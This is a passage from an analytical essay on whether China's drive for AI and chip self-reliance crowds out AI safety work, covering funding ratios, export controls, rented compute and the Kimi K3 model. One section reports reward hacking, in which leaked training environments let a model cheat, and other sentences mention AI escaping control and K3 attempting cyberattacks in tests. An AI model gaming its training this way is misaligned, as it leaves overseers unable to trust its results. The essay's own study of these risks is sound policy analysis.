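But this evidence is weak. The windows overlap, so each appearance of a word is usually counted in 15 of them, and the 135 windows for "stability" represent only about nine appearances. The leading American term, "robustness", seems to have appeared once. The choice of texts also affects the result, because officials who write rules for chatbots have little reason to mention lithography machines. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement and that their material covers a short period. Their study compares places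 rather than years, so it cannot show whether one subject pushed out another.

In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, a much larger study led from Oxford University, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) examined change over time. They collected 482,220 articles that Chinese official newspapers published between 2005 and 2021 with "innovation", "science and technology" or "technology" in the title. They then counted terms related to technology security, such as "network security" and "data sovereignty", and terms related to decoupling, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

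The first group became much more common after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how American technology companies helped the agency to spy. The second rose sharply from April 2018, when the United States banned sales to ZTE. Tan and colleagues call these events "knowledge shocks", unexpected news that changes how officials see a risk. Chinese ministries had disagreed about foreign technology, which the commerce ministry generally favoured more than the armed forces did. After the shocks, they shared a concern. Before 2018, only specialist security newspapers paid much attention to decoupling, and only sporadically. Afterwards, general and economic newspapers covered it too.

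Tan and colleagues considered whether Xi Jinping's rise explained the change, but found no immediate shift in the newspapers after he became party leader in late 2012. Xi's speeches on technology did not mention network or information security until August 2013, two months after the first Snowden reports. Party and government documents followed a similar pattern to the newspapers, so the change went beyond propaganda.

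In the same study, the terms "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" levelled off from 2018 and then declined. Self-reliance therefore seems to have displaced enthusiasm for openness, at least in print. Tan and colleagues did not count terms for technical safety, and the articles they studied end a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few Chinese newspapers had reason to discuss the alignment of language models.

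Researchers could extend the method to later years by counting words such as "alignment" (对齐) and "loss of control" (失控). If self-reliance displaces safety, these words should become less common after each American restriction. The chip controls of October 2022 would be hard to use because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, which gave newspapers another reason to write about AI risks. The restrictions of October 2023 and December 2024 would be better tests.

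### Xi's Politburo session and the Five-Year Plan

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's leading group of about two dozen officials, held a study session on the development and regulation of AI. According to MERICS, Xi called for a nationwide effort to achieve self-reliance and build an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and software. MERICS also noticed less emphasis than before on openness and integration with the rest of the world.

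The official summary is more balanced than this suggests. One paragraph of Xi's remarks is about breakthroughs in basic research, advanced chips and basic software. In another, about risk, he calls for laws, ethical guidelines, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Most of the rest is about data, industrial uses, government support, education and international cooperation. Self-reliance comes first in the headline, before practical applications and "healthy and orderly" development, but it does not get much more space than risk.

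Xi used "controllable" (可控) for both self-reliance and safety. In the passage on chips and software, it means that foreigners cannot stop China from using its technology, while in the passage on risk, it means that people can control what AI does. An official who hears both in one speech may well see them as parts of the same task, and perhaps underestimate how much a company has to choose between them when it assigns work to its engineers.

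The gap is wider in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The party set out the plan's main points in recommendations in October 2025, and the national legislature approved the full plan in March 2026. The party devotes a whole section of the recommendations to self-reliance in science and technology, where it calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits and basic software. It covers AI governance in a single sentence, asking for better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. It also lists AI among the new fields in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities.

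Comparing the two by length is a little unfair because the section on self-reliance also covers machine tools, scientific instruments and biomanufacturing. The change between plans is more informative. Tan and colleagues found that Xi connected technology with national security only once when he introduced the 13th plan in 2015, but made coordinating development and security a general principle of the 14th in 2020. The party's 2020 recommendations contained much less on governing AI than its 2025 ones. Both aims have therefore gained space since then, though self-reliance started with far more.

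### The chip fund and safety grants

China has set up three national investment funds for the chip industry. MERICS puts the first, from 2014, at 139 billion yuan, the second at 204 billion and the third, announced in 2024, at 340 billion (about $47 billion). A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. The third chip fund is a main investor in the AI fund, so adding the two would count much of the AI fund's money twice.

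Grants for AI safety are harder to find. The National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, will support nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026), but that total covers all the sciences, so we can't tell how many projects concern AI safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an estimate that donors gave 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, but this too covers all scientific research. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described the funding for independent safety researchers as "basically no money".

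A ratio therefore has to rest on an assumption. Concordia AI, the Chinese AI safety organisation, has identified 28 key groups that study frontier AI safety in China. Suppose that each group receives 10 million yuan a year, enough for perhaps 20 researchers and some compute:

28 × 10 million yuan = 280 million yuan a year

340 billion yuan ÷ 280 million yuan ≈ 1,200

The third chip fund would then be about 1,200 times as large as a year of safety grants. But the fund's registration runs for 15 years, so it is fairer to compare one year with one year:

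340 billion yuan ÷ 15 ≈ 22.7 billion yuan a year

22.7 billion yuan ÷ 280 million yuan ≈ 81

Even if the groups received five times this amount, the chip fund would still be 16 times as large. The exact ratio is a guess, but the fund is far larger under any plausible assumption.

The ratio also compares different kinds of money. The chip fund's registered capital is what its shareholders have committed to pay in, often in stages, and some of it may remain unspent for years. The fund buys stakes in companies, which it may later sell at a profit, or it may lose the money if a company fails, as the state-backed chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup did. A research grant pays for salaries and computing and is not recovered. Chip factories also cost far more than safety teams, which mainly need people and access to models. The fund supports chips for phones and cars as well as AI, while the grant figure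 excludes companies' own spending on safety.

Whether chip funding displaces safety funding depends mostly on where the money would have gone otherwise. The third fund's shareholders are mainly the finance ministry and state-owned banks and companies. If they had not invested in chips, they would probably have chosen another industry, and the banks seem unlikely to have funded research on deceptive models. The first fund dates from 2014, when China had hardly any frontier AI safety research to displace.

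Independent safety groups are short of money partly because of rules that a smaller chip fund would not change. Foreign charities that want to fund work in China must register an office there or go through a Chinese partner and send the money to that partner's bank account. Corvino argues that the charity rules and the funding system favour established institutions.

The government could still afford to spend far more on safety without noticeably slowing its chip programme. On the assumptions above, 1 per cent of the third chip fund (3.4 billion yuan) would pay for all 28 groups for 12 years.

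### Papers, laboratories and evaluators

Concordia AI has counted Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety since before the third chip fund began. The first column below comes from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the other figures come from EconoTimes' account of Concordia's July 2026 report.

| | Six months to spring 2024 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a month | Nearly 15 on average | About 36 | 57 |
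| Key research groups | 11 | Not given | 28 (in the July 2026 report) |

Monthly output of safety research almost quadrupled in a little over two years. In that time, the government announced the third chip fund and Xi called for a nationwide effort on AI self-reliance. The growth rules out the simplest version of the displacement hypothesis, that the push for self-reliance makes safety research shrink.

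Growth may have slowed slightly. Output doubled about every 13 months at the rate between the first two counts, and about every 15 months at the rate between the second and third. But a conference deadline could also explain the difference, since it could easily add or remove ten papers in one month. The counts also don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research rose, because research on what models can do was growing quickly too.

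China also has more organisations that test AI or set standards for it. The state research institute CAICT has run safety evaluations since April 2024 and invites companies to register for them, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. In Chinese it is called a research network, and much of its capacity belongs to existing members. The standards committee TC260 has since set up an AI safety working group, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

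New organisations can exist mainly on paper, so what the companies do matters too. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese models it reviewed. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), two organisers of a Chinese AI safety community estimate that each of the main companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They were seeking donations and investment to provide such staff, so they had an interest in finding a shortage. But they also say that several of the companies' employees have taken their courses, which gives them some basis for the estimate.

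CMLKevin and Sun are most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the task properly. They report that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the code's change history. A model that found the leaks could use them to cheat, and might learn to look for similar shortcuts elsewhere. Fixing such faults would require careful engineering but no new chip.

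CMLKevin and Sun say that companies assign few people to safety work because project leaders want senior researchers to improve capabilities and because slower development seems too expensive. A company with unlimited Nvidia chips might give the same reasons, which suggests that commercial competition draws more attention and money away from safety than self-reliance does.

Self-reliance could still plausibly draw resources away from safety inside a company. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, heard that one effect of the shortage of foreign chips is that Chinese laboratories have to spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists this among its main findings. If 20 engineers spent three months moving a model, that would take five person-years, as much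 work as a five-person safety team does in a year. The effect on safety depends on what those engineers would have done instead. If CMLKevin and Sun are right about project leaders, most would have worked on making the model more capable.

### Zhang Yaqin's 10 per cent

On 24 March 2024 Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University and former president of Baidu, told the China Development Forum in Beijing that AI developers should spend 10 per cent of their funds on studying risk. According to Yicai Global, he thought the risks were still manageable but would grow quickly as AI moved from software into robots, drones and links with the human brain, and then into financial and military systems. He said scientists and companies should therefore "simultaneously develop and govern".

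Zhang had supported a higher figure five months earlier, in a joint statement with Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside research in the same proportion. The lower figure may have been an attempt to propose something companies might accept.

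No large Chinese developer is known to have adopted it, and the government has not made it compulsory. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The companies promised to organise staff for safety and to test their models, but not to spend a minimum amount. AI Safety in China reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had since created a safety department.

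Staff numbers give a rough idea of how far companies are from Zhang's target. About 200 researchers appear on DeepSeek's papers, and a tenth of them would be 20 people, two to four times the size of the team that CMLKevin and Sun estimate for a typical leading company. At a company the size of Alibaba, the difference would be much greater. But salaries are only part of a developer's budget, so a company could also reach 10 per cent by giving a small team a lot of compute.

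The proposal could make displacement easier to detect. If companies had to report what they spent on risk research, anyone could see whether its share of their spending fell when they moved to domestic chips. But the requirement would also tempt companies to relabel ordinary work as risk research. A company could count its filter for banned political topics and meet the target without examining any dangerous capabilities.

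### Other explanations for the gap

Self-reliance and safety may have grown together because both benefit from the importance leaders attach to AI. The Carnegie Endowment observes that since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China has continued to pursue self-sufficiency and begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. Sometimes the same people are involved in both. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session, warned about loss of control at the World AI Conference that summer, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In November 2026 the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down.

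Shocks can also draw attention to safety. The spread of the AI agent OpenClaw prompted technical work as well as official warnings. Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a security framework, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute made a tool for auditing the agent. This response resembled the one the ZTE ban had prompted on chips, though it was smaller, and it did not require a halt in chipmaking.

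Officials who give safety a low priority may simply consider the danger remote. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI might escape human control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Whether or not that estimate is right, it would lead to the same ranking in a country with all the chips it wanted.

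Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories short of compute have less of it for testing and are more likely to cut corners. On this view, domestic chips would help safety research, contrary to the displacement hypothesis. The argument is partly right, since thorough tests can require thousands of long runs, which university groups often cannot afford. But it also serves the interests of companies that want more chips, and nothing obliges them to use the extra capacity for tests. A laboratory that devotes 1 per cent of its compute to safety would double its testing if its supply doubled and the share stayed the same. If it used all the new chips to train a larger model, it would have a more capable system but do no additional testing.

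MERICS reported in 2025 that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources in China were unused, after local governments and companies had rushed to invest. Much of this equipment was probably unsuitable for training leading models, but some of it could run tests on smaller open-weight ones. If officials offered it to university safety groups, money already spent on self-reliance would also support safety research.

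Content control may compete with technical safety more directly than chips do. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information, and that laboratories mostly treated it as a compliance matter. Guo and Zhang found a similar emphasis in the Chinese texts, where generated content and labelling had the strongest connections to other well-connected terms. CAICT's testing platform covers "public order and morality" as well as gender bias and violent content, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of an AI safety institute.

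A company must satisfy the content rules before it can launch many public services, but it can launch them without having studied deception. If it has ten people who know how to test and adjust a model's answers, it will probably give them the compulsory work first. Technical safety needs these same people, but not the engineers who design chip factories. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, because a team that learns to make a model refuse political questions can use similar methods for questions about weapons. Officials are also widening their interests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a new state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers.

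Safety also receives a small share of resources in other countries. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that it accounted for about 2 per cent of AI research papers worldwide between 2017 and 2022. In July 2023 the American company OpenAI made a promise like the one Zhang wanted, saying it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much compute, although no foreign government was withholding chips from OpenAI.

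Government budgets elsewhere give a more mixed picture. In 2022 the US Congress approved $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and in 2024 it allowed up to $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute, a ratio of 3,900 to 1. The institute was not Washington's only spending on AI safety, but the gap is at least as striking as China's. Self-reliance could still be a cause, however, because the United States was also trying to make more of its own chips. Britain, which was not trying to build a complete chip industry, promised in 2023 up to £1 billion for semiconductors over ten years and an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, a ratio of 10 to 1. This fits the displacement hypothesis, although Britain was also preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety that year, which gave it a separate reason to fund safety work.

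## Do export controls and domestic substitution bear out the self-reliance case?

The argument for self-reliance as an AI security measure assumes that foreign governments can seriously harm Chinese AI by withholding technology, and that Chinese production can reduce that danger at a bearable cost. Two events in 2026 help test these assumptions. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. In November, the United States restricted the overseas data centres where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not buy.

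### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Earlier American controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental abroad. The pseudonymous writer Sleepy (2026) describes an early case of such rental in *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's Great AI Migration"). In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers. They carried 60 hard disks holding 80 terabytes of data, because sending it over a network might have taken months. They planned to bring home only the trained parameters, a few hundred gigabytes. Companies later let their staff log in from China, did the most demanding training abroad, and used chips at home to answer users' questions.

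Data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from 10 megawatts of computing equipment in 2021 to more than 900 by the end of 2025, partly to serve Chinese customers. Sleepy cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies could have access to the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

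The US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) closed most of this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and customers from other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days to obtain a licence.

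Compute becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 chips and describes that number as almost useless for models that need clusters of 10,000. It could still be enough to train some models, though. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, at a reported cost of $5.576 million. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed, the training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The same run would take about 155 days on 750 chips. But Kimi K3 uses 2.8 times as many parameters as V3 for each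 piece of text, so training it on the same amount of text would take over 14 months, even if the chips worked equally efficiently.

Chinese companies cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading work across data centres. The bureau adds together data centres that share work over a network, and the equivalent of a million H100s would require more than 1,300 separate sites of 750 chips each. Sleepy notes that if a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, officials may presume that its chip supplier knew of a violation.

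The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Another part makes it harder for Chinese designers to show foreign factories that their chips fall outside the controls. Liu Xi of Guohai Securities (2026), in *美国对华AI限制再升级*, thinks a Chinese company will in practice have to be on an American list of approved designers to have an advanced chip made abroad.

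Some companies abandoned contracts before the rule took effect. Sleepy reports that on 4 November Oracle gave up a five-year, $7 billion agreement to provide Tencent with about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, after American officials objected. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million lease in Indonesia it had wanted for its next model. The full effect will depend on how many licences Washington grants after the 90 days expire in February 2027.

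### Chinese reactions

The Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and abusing export controls, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign critics also say that China's own security doctrine defines national security too broadly. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported in *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制*. The Chinese text of the Commerce Ministry's reply discusses market rules, the agreement between the two presidents and the stability of supply chains, but not self-reliance, and neither ministry told Chinese companies what to use instead.

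Financial analysts were quicker to draw that conclusion. Wang Haimin (2026) reported in *国泰海通计算机首席分析师杨林* that Yang Lin of the broker Guotai Haitong expected the rule to speed up purchases of Chinese chips and improve the software for them. Liu Xi also thought it made independent and controllable compute more urgent. Both recommended shares in companies that would benefit, and brokers earn money when people trade. Liu warned, however, that the outcome depends on how fast Chinese factories can increase advanced production and packaging. This warning is more useful than the recommendation because it goes against the broker's interest.

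The technology commentary account Xinzhi Guanchasuo (2026) makes a fuller case in *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* ("China Must Not Build Its AI Industry into Nvidia's Overseas Customer"). It argues that renting made commercial sense but carried a structural risk, because American chips remain subject to American rules wherever they are and whoever owns the building that houses them. It also admits that Chinese chips still lag in communication between chips, memory bandwidth, software and recovery from faults. It would judge progress by whether a cluster of thousands of chips can finish a real training run cheaply, rather than by how many chips China ships.

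Its recommendations combine self-reliance with the selective view. Companies would train their most important models on the best hardware they could obtain reliably and move fine-tuning and everyday use to Chinese chips. It predicts that ordinary commercial demand would improve these chips more than government purchases would. It says self-reliance does not mean building a second Nvidia in isolation, and it recommends that China keep working with cloud companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

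Sleepy uses a historical comparison. In 1959 the Soviet Union withheld a promised model of an atomic bomb, and in 1964 China exploded its own bomb. This shows that a cut-off can fail to stop a determined state. But unlike a bomb programme, which has no customers and needs to succeed only once, AI companies need more and better chips every year and must sell what they make with them.

### What Chinese factories can replace

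Estimates of Huawei's output differ, but all put it at a small fraction of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites a 2026 estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against about 6.89 million on the American side. That is 0.9 to 2.3 per cent as much computing power. If a B300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, Huawei's output would equal 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. The chips that Chinese companies could access abroad equalled a million H100s, or two and a half to six years of Huawei's production at that rate.

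The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is more generous, assuming that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both organisations use their figures to argue for strict controls. But these comparisons also depend heavily on Nvidia's output. In CFR's projection, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 and still falls further behind. A Chinese hospital or bank would benefit from the extra chips regardless of how many Nvidia made.

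Quality and cost are further obstacles. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and produces about a third as many working chips. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, fabrication would cost 4.2 to 4.5 times as much per working chip:

1.4 × 3 = 4.2

1.5 × 3 = 4.5

Fabrication is only part of the price of a finished AI chip, and the government may well accept such costs for power grids or the armed forces. They are harder to bear for a company that must answer millions of questions a day. Memory is also a limit, since Chinese makers were still well behind Micron when Wang Zhihong and colleagues compared them.

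Chinese companies have also obtained chips through intermediaries. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Information has reported that more than $7 billion of Nvidia sales to China were connected with one of Megaspeed's executives. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 230,000 chips. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the money would have paid for other equipment. These chips should not be added to the million rented chips, because a company like Megaspeed may have kept its chips abroad and rented them out. Users of smuggled chips cannot count on repairs or further deliveries, so such chips are a poor basis for security.

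China's pursuit of self-reliance causes part of the shortage. In January 2026 Washington began to consider applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, with a cap on volume, third-party testing and a ban on military use. IAPS, an American think tank that opposes such sales, calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that selling the maximum allowed would increase China's total processing power by over 250 per cent from its projected 2026 level. If Beijing turned down these chips to protect Huawei's market, Chinese developers could lose more compute than Huawei supplies.

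Scholars at Fudan University argue in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) that a complete cut-off might speed up China's own chip production, while limited sales of weaker chips could keep China a follower for a long time. IAPS and the Fudan scholars can both be right, because IAPS is counting the compute China would have soon and the Fudan scholars are considering its chip industry in later years.

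### Rhodium's projections to 2030

In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the American research firm Rhodium Group estimated how American policy and Chinese production might interact. It compared scenarios by the ratio of computing equipment installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, President Trump seeks a deal with Beijing and Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington blocks unlicensed remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission for H200 sales.

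| Scenario | US-China gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are projections, and Rhodium considers neither policy the most likely. It expects muddled policy, with Washington worried about Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers gaining and losing influence. Even the looser scenario assumes that the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has not yet managed to do.

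If American compute in 2030 is set at 100 in every case, Chinese companies would have 20 under looser controls and 6 under strict enforcement. Fast growth in Chinese production would raise those figures to 33 and 20. The gain is about 14 points under either policy, but it would increase Chinese compute by two-thirds under looser controls and more than triple it under strict enforcement.

On the same figures, if Chinese production is slow, moving from looser to stricter controls would take away about 14 of China's 20 points. More than two-thirds of its compute under looser controls would therefore depend on American permission. This calculation assumes that American compute grows equally under both policies, and the published ratios are rounded. The result is still good evidence for the self-reliance camp, because a smaller gap may not make China safer if Washington can widen it again by withdrawing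 licences.

Home production would still not remove the danger. In the best case under strict enforcement, Chinese companies would have a fifth of America's compute in 2030, and until then they would have less than if they had kept buying and renting it.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between models

Despite this shortage of compute, Chinese models have come close to American ones. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5, and later published the weights. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot calls K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

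In *Kimi K3实测*, the technology blogger Laobian Liao Keji (2026) reports that K3 was slightly behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall on Moonshot's own tests, but ahead of other models. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.7 points above Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, K3 got 93.5 per cent, Fable 5 92.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1, according to a copy of Moonshot's model card. K3 is only one or two questions away from each of the others, so the test can no longer separate the best models.

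Other evaluations support Moonshot's general claim. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares the two Chinese releases, places K3 "very near the frontier". K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents. Unlike R1, it was not especially cheap, at $15 per million output tokens. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought K3 could narrow the American lead to weeks.

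That estimate compares only models that the public can use, so it leaves out Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5. A gap measured between two release dates can also widen again when the next American model comes out.

K3 is evidence of what a company can do with little compute, but not of what Chinese chips can do. Moonshot searched worldwide for Nvidia chips, and Sleepy describes it as the most energetic of the Chinese companies renting chips abroad. DeepSeek's experience is more relevant to domestic substitution. It had trouble training R2 on Huawei's chips, but Sleepy reports that a cluster of about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs has since completed post-training of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. Post-training teaches an already trained model to reason and follow instructions, and usually needs much less compute than the initial training.

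### How strong models and scarce compute coexist

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its best model is, because training any one model uses only a small part of it. Companies use the rest for experiments, failed attempts, rival models and serving customers. A seventh of America's compute can be enough to train a few excellent models if their developers concentrate it.

Like DeepSeek's models, K3 saves compute by using only a few of its experts at a time. According to Moonshot's model card, each layer that has experts contains 896, and K3 uses 16 of them for each token, along with two shared ones. This leaves 104 billion parameters active, or 3.7 per cent of the total. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces ordinary attention, which keeps data about every earlier token, with a method whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. Moonshot stores most of the weights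 as four-bit numbers, which take up about 1.4 terabytes instead of the 5.6 they would need at sixteen bits.

Moonshot said that its improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before. If a rival had seven times as much compute but used the older methods, its effective advantage would shrink to 2.8 times. As with DeepSeek's methods, the rival could restore its full advantage by adopting Moonshot's improvements, but Chinese developers can also learn from American research.

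A large gap in compute can also mean a fairly short delay. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best models, counting both more chips and better methods, grows tenfold each year. A developer with one *g*th as much would reach the same level after a delay of:

delay in years = log *g* / log 10

A fivefold gap in compute gives a delay of about 8 months, and a seventeenfold gap gives about 15 months. The growth rate is invented, and real developers do not all use the same share of their country's compute, but the example shows why Rhodium's ratios do not directly measure how far behind Chinese models will be.

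One of the main disagreements behind American policy is whether 15 months matters. Rhodium describes it as a dispute about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. If fully automated AI research gives the first country to get there a decisive lead, a short delay could be very harmful to the other, but if the benefits arrive gradually, the follower can catch up. The Chinese slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity depends on the same unsettled question.

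The shortage is much easier to see in services than in test scores. Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly reached the limit of what its chips could handle. It also negotiated for American cloud companies to run the model for overseas customers. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a lack of advanced compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has over 200 million daily users, and Sleepy reports that demand from such users takes chips away from training. American controls have therefore not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, but have made it harder for them to serve customers and train the next ones.

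### Whether the controls backfired

Some Americans think the controls have helped China. The Cipher Brief, a security publication, argues that they promoted self-reliance and forced Chinese companies to find designs that need less hardware. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) reported a similar finding, that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. The Asia Society draws the opposite conclusion from how Chinese companies have adapted. It says that their use of inferior hardware and rented chips proves that the controls are working, because the controls were meant to make progress slower and more expensive.

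The answer depends partly on whether researchers look at chip suppliers or their customers. Export controls help a Chinese chip designer by removing its strongest competitor, but harm a model developer that wanted to buy the competitor's product. The answer also depends on whether researchers count a chokepoint as removed when a Chinese product exists or only when customers choose it. China's pen-tip steel would meet only the first standard.

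A good study would also have to estimate what China would have done without controls. Officials were calling for core technologies in 2006, and the first national chip fund dates from 2014, years before the ban on ZTE. Researchers could compare chip products that came under American controls with similar ones that did not, before and after each rule. If Chinese production rose equally in both groups, government policy or ordinary growth would explain the rise better than the controls.

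Competition between Chinese companies is another explanation for their progress. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, David Lin (2026) argues that market forces have driven Chinese AI as much as the state has. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. More than 30 provincial governments finance rival companies. A developer in a price war has good reason to save compute even if it can buy every chip it wants. Chip shortages probably strengthened this incentive, but American policy did not necessarily cause DeepSeek's and Moonshot's efficient designs.

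### What the three camps can conclude

The self-reliance camp has strong support for its view that outsiders are able and willing to restrict Chinese AI. The November rule is especially good evidence because it reached companies that had followed the earlier rules and used data centres in third countries. It also weakens the advice to rely on several suppliers, since cloud companies in different countries are not independent suppliers if they all use Nvidia's chips. But the camp cannot claim that Chinese production will soon replace what the rule takes away, or that refusing foreign chips in the meantime makes China more secure.

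Supporters of selective self-reliance can cite K3 as evidence that better methods make up for a good deal of missing hardware, and that open release can bring in foreign partners who have chips. The Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong's warning that outside pressure does not automatically produce progress also looks sound, given Huawei's output. The case for selective self-reliance is weakest for large training runs, where neither a second supplier nor a better algorithm has replaced thousands of fast, connected chips.

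The writers who put behaviour first consider K3's existence the most important fact. The model's attempts to develop cyberattacks in American and British tests show that a shortage of chips has not kept dangerous abilities out of Chinese models, so Chinese regulators cannot wait for self-reliance before dealing with those abilities.

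## Does the self-reliance view make agreement on shared AI risks harder?

China and the United States have reason to cooperate on some AI risks even while they compete over chips, because an AI system that escapes control, or helps terrorists make a weapon, could harm people far from the country that built it. The self-reliance view could make this cooperation harder. Anyone who thinks that falling behind is dangerous in itself will distrust a proposal to slow down, especially one from the country that restricts China's access to chips. And because *anquan* covers both secure supply and the safe behaviour of AI systems, Chinese negotiators can treat export controls as a proper subject for talks on AI safety. They did so at the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where by China's own account its delegation protested against American restrictions.

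### Safety as containment

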